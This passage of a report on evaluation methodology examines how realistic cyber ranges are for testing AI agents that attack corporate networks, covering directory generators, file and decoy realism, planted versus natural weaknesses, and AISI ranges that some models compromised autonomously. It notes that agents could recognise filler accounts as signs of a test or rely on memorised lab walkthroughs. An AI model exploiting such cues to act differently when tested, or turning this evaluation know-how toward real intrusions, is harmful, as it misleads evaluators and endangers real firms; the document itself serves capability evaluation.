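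*ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) compares its generated directories with that of a real university, which has about 100,000 nodes, 1.2 million edges and 30,000 users. The generator divides each directory into tiers. The top tier contains accounts and machines that control the entire directory, the next contains company servers, and the lowest contains ordinary users and workstations. Administrators receive rights over their own tier and those below. The generator then adds mistakes, such as a powerful account logged in to a lower-tier machine or an ordinary user with rights over a higher-tier one. Whoever runs the generator chooses how often these mistakes occur.

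The team compared the university with a "secure" ADSynth graph, which has few mistakes, and with graphs of about the same size from ADSimulator. DBCreator could not produce graphs that large, so its results come from smaller ones.

| Measure | University | ADSynth, secure setting | Older generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.00008 | 0.00012 | Much higher |
| Most sessions for one user | About 20 | About 20 | Unlike the university |
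| Regular users with a path to Domain Admins | About 0.02% | About 0.02% | – |
| Largest choke point | Over 80% of shortest paths | Over 80% | 20% to 40% |
| Links to remove to break all shortest paths | Close to ADSynth's | 29 | About 600 (ADSimulator) |

The agreement on sessions and exposed users is weak evidence of realism, because anyone running ADSynth can set the maximum number of sessions and the rate of mistakes directly. The choke points and the number of links to remove are better evidence, since no setting controls them directly. They also affect how hard the range is for an agent. An agent that moves at random has a good chance of finding a route in a directory with hundreds of separate ones, but at the university nearly every route runs through a few nodes. A randomly filled directory would therefore probably make the example range too easy.

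The density figures don't quite fit the university directory's stated size, which implies a density of 0.00012, the same as ADSynth's. Rounding might explain the mismatch, since about 122,000 nodes would give 0.00008. Another result suggests that the older generators have misled researchers. Two published algorithms for deciding which edges to block worked on ADSimulator's graph but returned errors on both ADSynth's graph and the university's. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the algorithms fail on realistic graphs in general.

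They also found that their own tool gives users too many sessions. In the ADSynth graph, each of the 30 users with the most sessions has more than 17, while many of the university's top 30 have fewer than two. The generator picks each user's number of sessions at random between zero and the limit, so the average is probably near the middle of that range, whereas most people log in to one or two machines. A captured computer in an ADSynth directory would therefore give the attacker too many accounts. Builders can fix this by drawing the numbers from the login records of real firms.

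The comparison is based on one university, and other organizations may be far more exposed. Robbins gave a reduction to 5% of users as an example goal, which would be an odd choice if most firms were already near 0.02%.

A small range can't reproduce a share as low as 0.02%, which is about six people at the university. One exposed account among the 60 in the example range is already 1.7%. Builders usually give the agent a login that leads to domain control, so they measure its success rate in cases where a path exists. At the university, only about one login in 5,000 has a mapped path. An agent could still gain domain control from the other logins, for example with a password from a shared folder, which the graph doesn't include. The builders should therefore include variants of the example range in which the starting account has no mapped path, and weight them by the share of such accounts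 at the volunteer firms.

### What small labs get wrong

GOAD began as a practice lab for human testers, and researchers now use it to evaluate agents, as in *PentestJudge* (2025). It has five servers in three domains and planted weaknesses of many classes, including reused passwords, excessive permissions and overly generous trusts, so it is a good test of whether an agent knows each class. Dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, reports that his own harness, which has specialized agents for these classes, covered 96% to 100% of the lab's attack techniques with nine models, compared with 21% to 54% without the harness. He checked before testing that every planted weakness was active, so his agents never faced a missing class. At a real firm, most classes might be absent, and the agent would have to find the one that is present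 among thousands of accounts that don't help it.

The difference in the number of accounts is the easiest to see in a transcript, the record of an agent's commands and their output. The enterprise scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has 22 accounts, and the agent obtained all their credentials in one operation. If each account takes up 50 tokens in a listing, 22 accounts take 1,100 tokens and the university's 30,000 users take 1.5 million. An agent can read the whole short list, but it must filter the long one and remember what it has already ruled out. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026) claims that condensed scenarios favor models' short-term memory for this reason. The company sells large ranges and offers no data for the claim, but AISI has thanked it for helping to design and build the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

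In a small lab, nearly every account has a purpose. The builders start from a clean installation and add only what the attack needs, so anything unusual is a clue. Real directories contain remnants of old projects and hurried fixes. In *AD Miner*, a presentation on auditing directories, Besnard (2024) notes that many weaknesses "survived decades of bad practices". SpecterOps describes networks where every domain user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used them.

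Evaluators can look for this difference in a transcript by calculating the share of captured accounts that gave the agent no new machine or right. If the agent captures eight accounts in the example range and seven of them give it a new machine or right, the share is 12.5%. Reports from penetration tests at volunteer firms could supply the comparison, provided the testers recorded the useless accounts they captured.

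Filler accounts are an easy way to add dead ends, but agents may recognize the accounts as filler. Active Directory records when each account was created and roughly when it last logged in. If three thousand accounts were created on the same afternoon and none has ever logged in, an agent could infer that the network is a test.

As with public capture-the-flag challenges, models may have learned a public lab's solutions during training. GOAD's users are characters from *Game of Thrones*, and walkthroughs are available online. Happe and Cito gave their agent a list of likely user names, following a walkthrough whose author had compiled one from the Internet Movie Database. They searched the transcripts for shortcuts, such as an agent using a lab password before finding it in the network. They found none, but they tested OpenAI models from 2024, so evaluators should repeat the check with newer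 models.

### Cloud identity

The largest omission in on-premises ranges is the cloud directory. Firms that use Microsoft 365 have accounts in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory service, and many link these to Active Directory so that staff have a single login. An attacker who controls an account in one directory may then be able to take over accounts in the other. BloodHound covered only Active Directory at first, but SpecterOps has since added Entra ID and the paths between the two. The published descriptions of GOAD and of both large scenarios in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mention domain controllers and servers but no cloud directory.

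More than half of EU enterprises pay for cloud services, so the omission probably affects many of the firms that office ranges represent. It also removes possible attack routes, which weakens claims of inability. The example range defines success as control of the directory domain, a definition that doesn't apply to firms that have moved entirely to the cloud.

Most of the measures above carry over to the cloud. SpecterOps already analyzes each domain and each cloud tenant (one organization's separate area in the cloud service) as its own environment. Builders would need to add the share of accounts present in both directories, the share of domain administrators who also hold a powerful cloud role, and the smallest cut for paths that cross between the two directories. A cloud directory also contains object types that the example range lacks, such as applications and subscriptions.

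Reproducing a cloud directory is harder than measuring one, because the directory runs on the provider's computers and a cyber range is supposed to be contained. Builders could connect the range to a real test tenant, but the agent would need a route out of the range, and its attacks would reach a live commercial service. A local imitation would keep the agent contained but would have the usual limits of a simulation. If the builders of the example range do neither, they should limit their claim to firms whose accounts exist only in Active Directory, and ask the volunteer firms how common that still is.

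## Filling machines with realistic files, documents and credentials

An attacker who has taken over an account still has to find out what the other machines are for and which other accounts are worth having. Much of this information sits in files, such as a network diagram in a shared folder or a script with the database password typed into it. A freshly built machine has almost no such files. If the only document on a workstation in the example range contains a server's password, the agent has nothing to search through. Its success shows that it can use a password, but not that it could find one at a real firm.

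### A wiki that agents did not search

One attack path in AgentCyberRange requires the agent to read an invented company's wiki and source code. The agent first takes control of a server that runs Confluence, a program for company wikis. It then has to recover a wiki login from that server. The wiki contains credentials for GitLab, where the company keeps its source code. The agent can read the code to find an unknown flaw in another application and take over the machine running it. Liu and colleagues found that agents captured the server but didn't search the wiki systematically, so they never reached the source code. None of the six agent systems completed this path when given only the entry points. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built specifically for penetration testing, failed in the same way with the same prompt and budget.

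Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' weakness at gathering information, but their prompt may have contributed. In it, they told the agents to "Keep moving" and advised them that the score rewards breadth and that limited access to more machines usually beats full control of one. An agent that leaves its marker on the wiki server and moves on is following this advice. In another range, GPT-5.5 searched a database on a captured machine and found an administrator's credentials for the next one, so it can do this kind of search at least sometimes. Rerunning the wiki range without the advice would show how much of the failure came from the prompt.

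The size of the wiki also matters, and the paper doesn't report it. Ignoring 5 pages would be an odd mistake, but an agent that gives up on 5,000 may just be saving its budget.

### Useful items among everything readable

Evaluators can express how hard the search is as a signal-to-noise ratio, the number of useful items divided by the total number of items the agent can read. An item is useful if it contains a working password or key, or a fact the agent needs for its next step.

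In an earlier example, 6 of the range's 24 machines and 24 of a firm's 240 machines each held one working password in a file. Suppose the range has 4 readable documents per machine and the firm has 500. Then 6 of the range's 96 documents (6.25%) contain a password, compared with 24 of the firm's 120,000 (0.02%). An agent that opened documents at random would have to open about 14 on average to find its first password in the range and about 4,800 at the firm. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 14,000 tokens compared with 4.8 million. Counting passwords per 100 hosts made the range look only two and a half times as easy as the firm.

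Agents can search every file for the word "password", though, instead of opening documents at random. In the range, this search might return only the 6 useful files. At the firm it might return 1,200 files, most of them password policies, reset instructions and logins that expired years ago. The ratio among those results is 2%, and the agent would have to read about 48 of them to find a working password. Searching closes much but not all of the gap between the range and the firm, so evaluators should report the ratio both for all files and for the results of a few standard searches.

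Range builders should also report the share of saved passwords that still work. In a new range it is often 100%, because the builders had a reason for leaving each password. At a firm it may be far lower, and an agent wastes time on a failed login whenever it tries an expired password. In some of Liu and colleagues' ranges, a simulated defender also reacts to repeated failed logins.

To count the useful items at a volunteer firm, staff can run a script that compares passwords found in files with the current ones, but somebody has to read a document to judge whether it would help an attacker understand the network. If 0.02% of documents are useful, a random sample of 500 has only about a one in ten chance of including a useful one. If 2% of search results are useful, a sample of 100 would contain two on average.

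### Traces that use leaves on a machine

Ordinary use leaves traces on a computer besides documents. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) measured these traces, which they call wear and tear. They wanted to find out whether the traces distinguish people's computers from malware sandboxes, the isolated machines on which security companies run suspicious programs. This study comes closest of any to scoring the realism of a range's machines against real ones.

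Their program collected 44 traces from the system, disk, network, registry (where Windows and its programs keep their settings) and browser. They ran it on 270 real users' machines in 35 countries, mostly those of paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also collected 98 sets of traces from 16 operators' sandboxes and 22 from fresh Windows installations. The figures below are a selection and are apparently averages.

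| Trace | Real users' machines | Sandboxes | Fresh installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on the desktop | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Files in the recycle bin | 109 | 3 | 0 |
| Downloaded files | 340 | 3 | 0 |
| Different web addresses visited | 28,000 | 13.8 | 1.64 |
| Installed Windows updates | 794 | 19 | 2 |
| Events in the system log | 27,000 | 8,000 | 334 |
| Days since the first event in the system log | 370 | 1,700 | 0 |

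The last row shows that age alone doesn't make a machine look used. The sandboxes' logs went back more than four years but held fewer than a third as many events.

Miramirkhani and colleagues tested how well the traces separated the two groups by training decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, on half of the sandboxes, all the fresh installations and 71 real machines. The trees correctly classified 91 (92.86%) of 98 other machines, 49 sandboxes and 49 real ones. They mistook two sandboxes for real machines and five real machines for sandboxes. Trees that used only one category of trace were 93% to 96% accurate. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after the researchers removed the 20 most informative traces one at a time. Correcting a few conspicuous numbers, such as the count of files on the desktop, is therefore not enough to make a machine resemble a used one.

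The 92.86% may be somewhat too high. Fifty of the 98 sandbox observations came from the crawlers of a single search engine, and a random split probably put similar machines in both halves of the data. The real machines were also mostly personal computers, so their browser histories are a poor baseline for an office.

The study left out the users' own files, which matters more for an agent that reads. Miramirkhani and colleagues expected the contents of those files to be stronger evidence of use than the traces they collected, but gathering them would have seriously invaded users' privacy. Their method still suits the script that volunteer firms would run, because it returns nearly all its data as counts, sizes or numbers of days.

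Traces should also fit a machine's supposed age. Miramirkhani and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts a machine's age from eight traces, of which the number of installed applications has the most weight. If they measured age in years, as seems likely, the model's typical error was about 0.9 years on real machines and 2.1 years on sandboxes. The builders of the example range could fit a similar model to office machines and check whether a supposedly three-year-old workstation has three years' worth of traces.

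Range builders could produce traces of use by copying a real employee's machine, but they would have to remove everything private without removing those traces, and the copy would slowly go out of date. They could also start from a fresh installation, set the clock back, and have a script install and remove programs and browse the web. Miramirkhani and colleagues suggested both methods without trying either, and doubted that artificial ageing would be realistic enough.

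The saved image has to include signs of past use, because restoring it erases any that accumulated since. Operators restore a sandbox after each use, and evaluators restore a range between runs. If the builders save the image in March and an agent attacks it in October, the logs will have a seven-month gap unless the builders set the range's clock back to March.

### Generating folders and files

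Builders can generate a machine's folders and files from statistics about real file systems. *Generating Realistic Impressions for File-System Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2009) describes a program called Impressions that does this. Its default statistics come from snapshots of over 60,000 Windows file systems at one large corporation.

The program first builds the tree of folders, adding one at a time. The chance that a folder receives the new one is proportional to its current number of subfolders plus two. A folder with eight subfolders is five times as likely to get the next one as a folder with none (10 against 2). As on real disks, a few folders end up with many more subfolders than the rest. The program then draws each file's size, type and depth in the tree from the statistics, and puts the file in a folder at that depth.

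To check the result, Agrawal and colleagues plotted cumulative curves, such as the share of files below each size, for the generated disk and for the target statistics. Over 20 trials, the largest gap between the two curves averaged 4 percentage points for file size and 5 for file depth. The builders of the example range can measure the same gap between their machines and a volunteer firm's. They can also replace the default statistics with the firm's own, which would be wise because the corporate snapshots are around two decades old. The program took about eight minutes to create 20,000 files, and it reports its random seed so that another team can reproduce the disk exactly.

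The depth of a folder tree can affect how many files a search program finds. Agrawal and colleagues found that Google's desktop search tool for Linux indexed only files less than ten folders deep, and so missed 10% of the files on a typical disk. An agent that lists only the top few levels of a shared drive would miss files in the same way, but not in a range with a flat set of folders.

Impressions was made for testing storage and search software, however, and an agent can tell after reading one line that its files are fake. Their names are consecutive numbers, and their text is random words, drawn according to how common they are in English. An evaluator who counts these files as noise in the signal-to-noise ratio will therefore overestimate how hard the range is.

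### What decoy research offers

Defenders have a longer history of writing fake documents that have to convince a reader. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, who ran computers at a California laboratory, invented documents about the US Strategic Defense Initiative to keep an intruder connected while investigators traced the call. Companies now plant such decoys on their networks and get an alert when someone opens one.

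Liebowitz, Nepal and colleagues (2022), in *Deception for Cyber Defence*, distinguish a decoy's enticement, which is how well it attracts an intruder's attention, from its realism, which is how plausible an imitation it is. They measure enticement with a score called Topic Semantic Matching. A program extracts the main topics of the real documents in a repository, then calculates how close the decoy's words are in meaning to those topics. An earlier measure counted shared words, so it missed decoys that covered the same subject in different terms.

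Range builders, by contrast, want filler documents that are plausible but mostly dull. They could still use the score to check their planted clues. If the document with the server password scores highest among 2,000 files for the topics an intruder would look for, an agent that ranks the files will open it first, however many other files there are. A few of the most tempting documents should be useless, as they probably would be at a real firm.

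A comparable measure for passwords, called flatness, shows how easily a guesser can tell real passwords from fake ones. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) uses it in a study of decoy credentials and files written by language models. If a list has one real password and 19 perfect fakes, a guesser picks the real one 5% of the time. The builders of the example range could give a model lists that each contain one planted password and 19 filler ones. If it picked the planted one 60% of the time, the filler would be too easy to recognize.

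Realism is harder to score, and the standard in decoy research is often low. Liebowitz and colleagues want text to be coherent over a short passage, because an intruder using a search engine sees only snippets. They generated fake software projects by training on 3,254 public repositories, and required the code to look right at a glance but not to compile. That may fool a person in a hurry, but an agent can read the whole file and try to run it, and on the Confluence path it has to study source code closely to progress.

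### Text written by language models

Early language models produced documents with obvious faults. Liebowitz and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to generate a company wiki. The pages had sensible headings, but consecutive sections occasionally had the same name. Every page also began with an introduction and ended with references, whereas a real wiki probably has abandoned drafts and pages that contain nothing but a link. Images remained a problem for longer. Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* that a decoy's charts and tables must agree with its text and with the real documents it imitates, and that the image generators of the time tended to produce charts with unreadable labels and unconvincing data.

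Current language models can write a convincing memo, so the remaining faults probably show up across the collection rather than within any one document. If the builders send the same prompt 5,000 times, they are likely to get tidy documents of similar length and tone, with no typing errors and no notes that only their author could understand. An agent could learn to skip them. A rough check is to measure the share of documents that use the most common sequence of headings, and compare that share in the range with the share at a real firm. Varying the prompt by author, department and purpose should help, and so should leaving some documents unfinished.

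The other danger is that documents contradict each other. A model that writes each document separately may put the payroll system on different servers in two documents. Builders can avoid this by first writing down facts about the company, such as its staff, machines, projects and important dates, and including them in every request.

The builders should leave some contradictions in place, because old documents at a real firm mention machines that no longer exist and people who have left. They can extract all the machine names from the documents and calculate the share that still exist. If that share is 98% in the example range and 70% at the volunteer firms, an agent in the range can trust nearly every machine name it reads, while one at a firm would waste time on machines that are gone. Outdated names should also fit the date of the document, so that a memo from 2021 gives the old server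 and one from 2024 gives the new one.

### Documents that belong to the same story

As Ghanem warned, ranges that software assembles from a library of vulnerabilities tend to lack facts shared across machines. A password found on one machine may work on another, but nothing around it explains whose it is or why it was left there.

Documents that don't connect the machines can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent tries every password it finds on every machine, and another reads the surrounding documents to work out where each password belongs. In an automatically assembled range, reading doesn't help the second agent, and the first wins. At a firm with thousands of expired passwords and a limit on failed logins, the second might do better. So even an evaluator who only wants to rank agents needs documents that connect the machines.

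In the Confluence path, the wiki leads to the source code and the code leads to the flaw. Six senior security experts helped build Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and few teams can get that much expert time. Generating the company's facts first and placing the weaknesses to fit them might take less of it, but Ghanem's doubts about automatic generation would apply until someone compared the result with a hand-built range.

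Builders can at least measure the connections by calculating the share of documents on each machine that correctly name a machine, account or project elsewhere on the network. If 12% of documents at the volunteer firms do this and 1% in the example range do, an agent that follows written clues has far fewer to follow in the range, even if both have the same number of files and working passwords.

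## Planted weaknesses and weaknesses that arise naturally

A working password in a shared folder is a planted weakness if the range's builders left it there for the agent to find, and a natural one if an administrator forgot about it. An agent may not be able to tell them apart, but evaluators can draw different conclusions from each.

### What builders gain and lose by planting

Builders who plant weaknesses know at least one route through their range. They can follow it themselves before the test to check that it works. If the agent then fails, they know that a route existed and that the agent didn't complete it within its limits. They can also divide the route into steps and give credit for partial progress.

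Designers who plant weaknesses have to decide how many the network has, of which classes, and how one leads to the next. In AgentCyberRange, about 28 of every 100 hosts lie on an attack path. That figure reflects the designers' choices, and a real firm's could be far higher or lower. Because a route is guaranteed, an agent can always succeed by persisting, whereas at a real firm it might search for days when no route exists.

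Builders who don't plant weaknesses install ordinary software, configure it as a firm would, and accept whatever flaws result. The mix of weaknesses can then be realistic, but only if the software and the administrators' habits resemble those of real firms. A network that security specialists set up last month has software flaws and the specialists' own mistakes, but no forgotten accounts from ten years ago.

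Nobody has a full list of a range's natural weaknesses, so when an agent fails, it may have missed an attack route, or there may have been none to find.

Few ranges contain only planted weaknesses, because real software has flaws of its own. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents found valid flaws outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. An agent can therefore reach its goal by a route that the builders' step-by-step scoring doesn't cover.

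### Injected bugs and natural bugs in software

Software testers faced this problem before range builders did, because measuring what share of bugs a tool finds requires programs whose bugs are already known. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that adds bugs to existing source code automatically. The system looks for parts of the input that a program reads but hardly uses, and inserts code that causes a memory error when those parts have a particular value. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it. The researchers put thousands of bugs into eight real programs this way.

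*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) tested whether injected bugs are a fair substitute for natural ones. The study used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, on 20 programs with injected bugs. The programs also contained 50 publicly known natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them. One likely reason is that the injected bugs sat close to the code the fuzzers' inputs usually reached, while the natural ones were further away. Newer injection methods had made injected bugs harder to find, but still much easier than natural ones.

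AI agents may differ from fuzzers because they can read code and reason about it. But an agent might notice that an inserted check serves no purpose, so injected bugs could be too easy for agents for a different reason.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition between AI systems, ended in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the organizers planted 70 flaws in the final. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws.

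The 77% pools seven teams, so it is an upper limit on what any one system found. Nobody knows how many natural flaws there were, so we can't calculate what percentage the 18 represent. If natural flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the 18 would be 77% of about 23, and the teams would have missed only five. But this method can fail badly. Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers found no natural bugs, so the same calculation would give a total of zero, when there were at least 50. A high score on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found most of the natural ones.

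### Benchmarks with real and synthetic flaws

Besides its eight networks, AgentCyberRange has tasks on 15 real web applications. The applications contain 110 flaws: 18 zero-days (flaws the software's makers did not know about), 56 publicly known flaws, and 36 synthetic flaws that the researchers added. The flaws belong to 17 classes, including SQL injection (tricking an application into running the attacker's database commands) and broken access control (missing checks on who may do what).

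Liu and colleagues excluded real flaws that an outsider could exploit only with inside knowledge of the program, such as the private names of its components. This makes the test fair, but it also means that even the real flaws are not a random sample, because it favors those that are easier to find.

GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of these tasks, or about 18 of the 110 flaws per attempt. An agent would get the same score by solving half of the synthetic flaws or all of the zero-days, and nothing else. Evaluators should therefore report a separate success rate for each type. The rate on publicly known flaws may also include some that the model memorized in training, while the zero-days are a better test of discovery until somebody publishes them.

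Because the researchers knew where the flaws were, they could also test what was limiting the agents. They repeated the tasks with hints, first naming the vulnerable web addresses and then adding the class of each flaw. With hints, GPT-5.5's score rose to 33.0%. Evaluators can't run this experiment on natural weaknesses until somebody has found them.

Builders also have less control over how difficult natural flaws are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, although success should fall as the rating rises if the ratings are accurate for these models. A small number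 of challenges at each level might explain this.

### The Last Ones, a route in 32 steps

AISI's range The Last Ones has a planted route of 32 steps. AISI describes its ranges of this kind as networks in which experts arranged hosts, services and flaws into attack chains. Counting completed steps shows differences between agents that never finish. In AISI's tests, no model before Claude Mythos Preview completed the range, so all earlier models would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. But Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, only six fewer than Mythos Preview. The steps are not equally hard, so 16 steps is not necessarily half the work.

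Mythos Preview's complete runs show that it could carry out a long attack that the builders knew to be possible, but not how often a real firm would have a comparable route.

AISI also warned in its report on Mythos Preview that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI then found that a newer version of Mythos Preview could also complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. Over the following months, the institute built harder ranges.

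### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

Zero Energy is the hardest of these. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes it as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report, SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

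The network has three directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Staff use a single login for many services, and administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no domain login. Its goal is to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in Administrator account.

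The evaluators can verify success by checking this hash against the correct one, without knowing the route in advance. They lose only the step-by-step score. They could recover some of it by recording results that don't depend on the route, such as the agent's first domain login and the first time it controls a machine in each forest.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
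| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some news coverage misleadingly compared this time with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range.

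Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this particular network. The calculation used earlier for a run of failures puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on it above about 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network and could have exploited the same mistakes in it, so they are weaker evidence about other networks.

The Astra results also help to interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because they show that a route existed. If AISI had tested only Sol, nobody could have said whether the network was secure or Sol had missed a route. According to Thesis9, AISI also says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

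Expert judgment was a poor guide to the range's difficulty. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the goal, though it takes this from another outlet's summary. Even if the summary is accurate, a design review can miss mistakes that builders make when they set up the machines.

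### The router error and other caveats

The builders of Zero Energy made such a mistake when they misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services and domain controllers from their starting machine without first capturing the outward-facing hosts. The models still had no login. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes this as an unintended start from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore not evidence that the models could have broken in from outside.

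The table lists other ways the network differs from real ones, along with the two caveats about the models and their task.

| Caveat | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Router error | Easier, because the agent could skip the outward-facing hosts |
| Credential Guard off | Easier than at firms that use it |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully patched network, but perhaps similar to a firm that patches late |
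| No response team, human or AI | Easier, because nobody acts on the alerts |
| No real users | Probably harder, because there is nobody to deceive |
| No cloud services or cloud logins | Unclear, because there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
| Small network without remnants of old systems | Unclear, for the same reasons |
| The models' cyber safeguards off | Easier than with the safeguards that apply in public use |
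| One narrow goal | Success doesn't show that the agent could steal data or stay hidden |

Credential Guard is a Windows feature that isolates the login data a computer keeps in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over other people's accounts from a compromised machine. AISI turned it off, along with the wider group of Windows protections it belongs to, because they worked badly with nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside other virtual machines). The choice of platform removed a defense that some real firms have. Evaluators can't tell how much this helped the models without knowing whether the successful runs relied on login data from memory.

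AISI also switched off the internet, so the models could not look up information or download tools during the test, as a real attacker could. Help Net Security reports that, in AISI's view, better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for this network, but the models might do worse at a real firm, because several of the caveats describe conditions that made the range easier.

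The router error is a natural weakness by the usual definition, since nobody planted it for the test. Real administrators misconfigure routers too. But the error occurred once in one range, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. In the next version, AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test the models starting from outside the network and from inside it. If the models still succeed from inside, the router error was not essential to that part of the attack.

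AISI has also looked for natural weaknesses in a system that people use for work, its own cloud-based research platform. Over two weeks, its staff had several AI models search a staging version (a copy for trying out changes) for misconfigurations. AISI reports that it found and fixed several real issues. A staging copy can have weaknesses from years of ordinary administration, which are hard to create in a new range. But it represents only one organization, and the owner has to trust the evaluators with whatever the agents find.

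### What "solved" supports on Zero Energy

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy provides evidence that an agent can find a route nobody prepared for it. Help Net Security describes the models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. According to Thesis9, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of the Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A single hardened network is enough to show that an agent can do this at least sometimes, though the router error made Zero Energy less hardened than designed.

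The range alone is not enough to estimate how many firms the models could break into. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the results neither prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization nor provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the range may be more secure than many live networks. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own. He bases this on the NCSC's experience of how firms protect themselves, information the range doesn't contain.

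To get closer to a share, evaluators would have to know which weaknesses the successful runs used. If all 23 used the same one, the result mainly reflects one mistake, and fixing it might stop both models. If they used ten different combinations, the network is more generally vulnerable, and similar networks probably are too. Evaluators should therefore report the number of distinct routes along with the success rate. They can name the classes of weakness, such as excessive permissions or insecure default settings, without publishing attack instructions.

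### Comparing weakness density with penetration tests

A cyber range's builders have a complete list of the weaknesses they planted, but penetration testers' reports give only a lower bound on the number of weaknesses in a firm's network. Directly comparing the two densities (exploitable weaknesses per 100 hosts) therefore makes the range look weaker, relative to the firm, than it is. The same testers should examine both networks, without seeing the range's design, and spend the same amount of time per machine on each.

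Suppose the builders of the example range planted 12 weaknesses: the six passwords in files mentioned earlier, four pieces of outdated software with known flaws, and two excessive permissions. Testers spend two days on its 24 machines. They find nine of the planted weaknesses and three natural ones. The same testers then spend 20 days at a volunteer firm with 240 machines and find 108 weaknesses.

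| Class | Planted in the range | Found in the range (planted + natural) | Range, found per 100 hosts | Firm, found per 100 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in files | 6 | 5 + 0 | 20.8 | 7.5 |
| Outdated software with known flaws | 4 | 3 + 1 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Excessive permissions | 2 | 1 + 0 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Insecure default settings | 0 | 0 + 2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Total | 12 | 9 + 3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

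The totals are close, but the range has almost three times the firm's rate of passwords in files and less than half its rate of excessive permissions. An agent that is good at searching files would do better in the range than at the firm, and one that is good at analyzing permissions would do worse.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the range is small. At the firm's rate, testers would find an average of 1.8 passwords on 24 machines. If the weaknesses occur independently, testers would find five or more only about 4% of the time, so this gap probably reflects the design. They would find an average of 2.4 excessive permissions, and one or none about 31% of the time, so the builders need data from more firms before adding permissions.

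The testers missed three of the 12 planted weaknesses, or 25%. If they also missed 25% at the firm, the 108 weaknesses they found there would be out of a total of 144. The real total may be higher than that, because Bundt and colleagues' results suggest that natural weaknesses can be much harder to find than planted ones.

A second team of testers can provide another estimate of the number of natural weaknesses on a network. If the first team finds eight and the second finds six, including four that the first also found, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the teams have found ten, so about two remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

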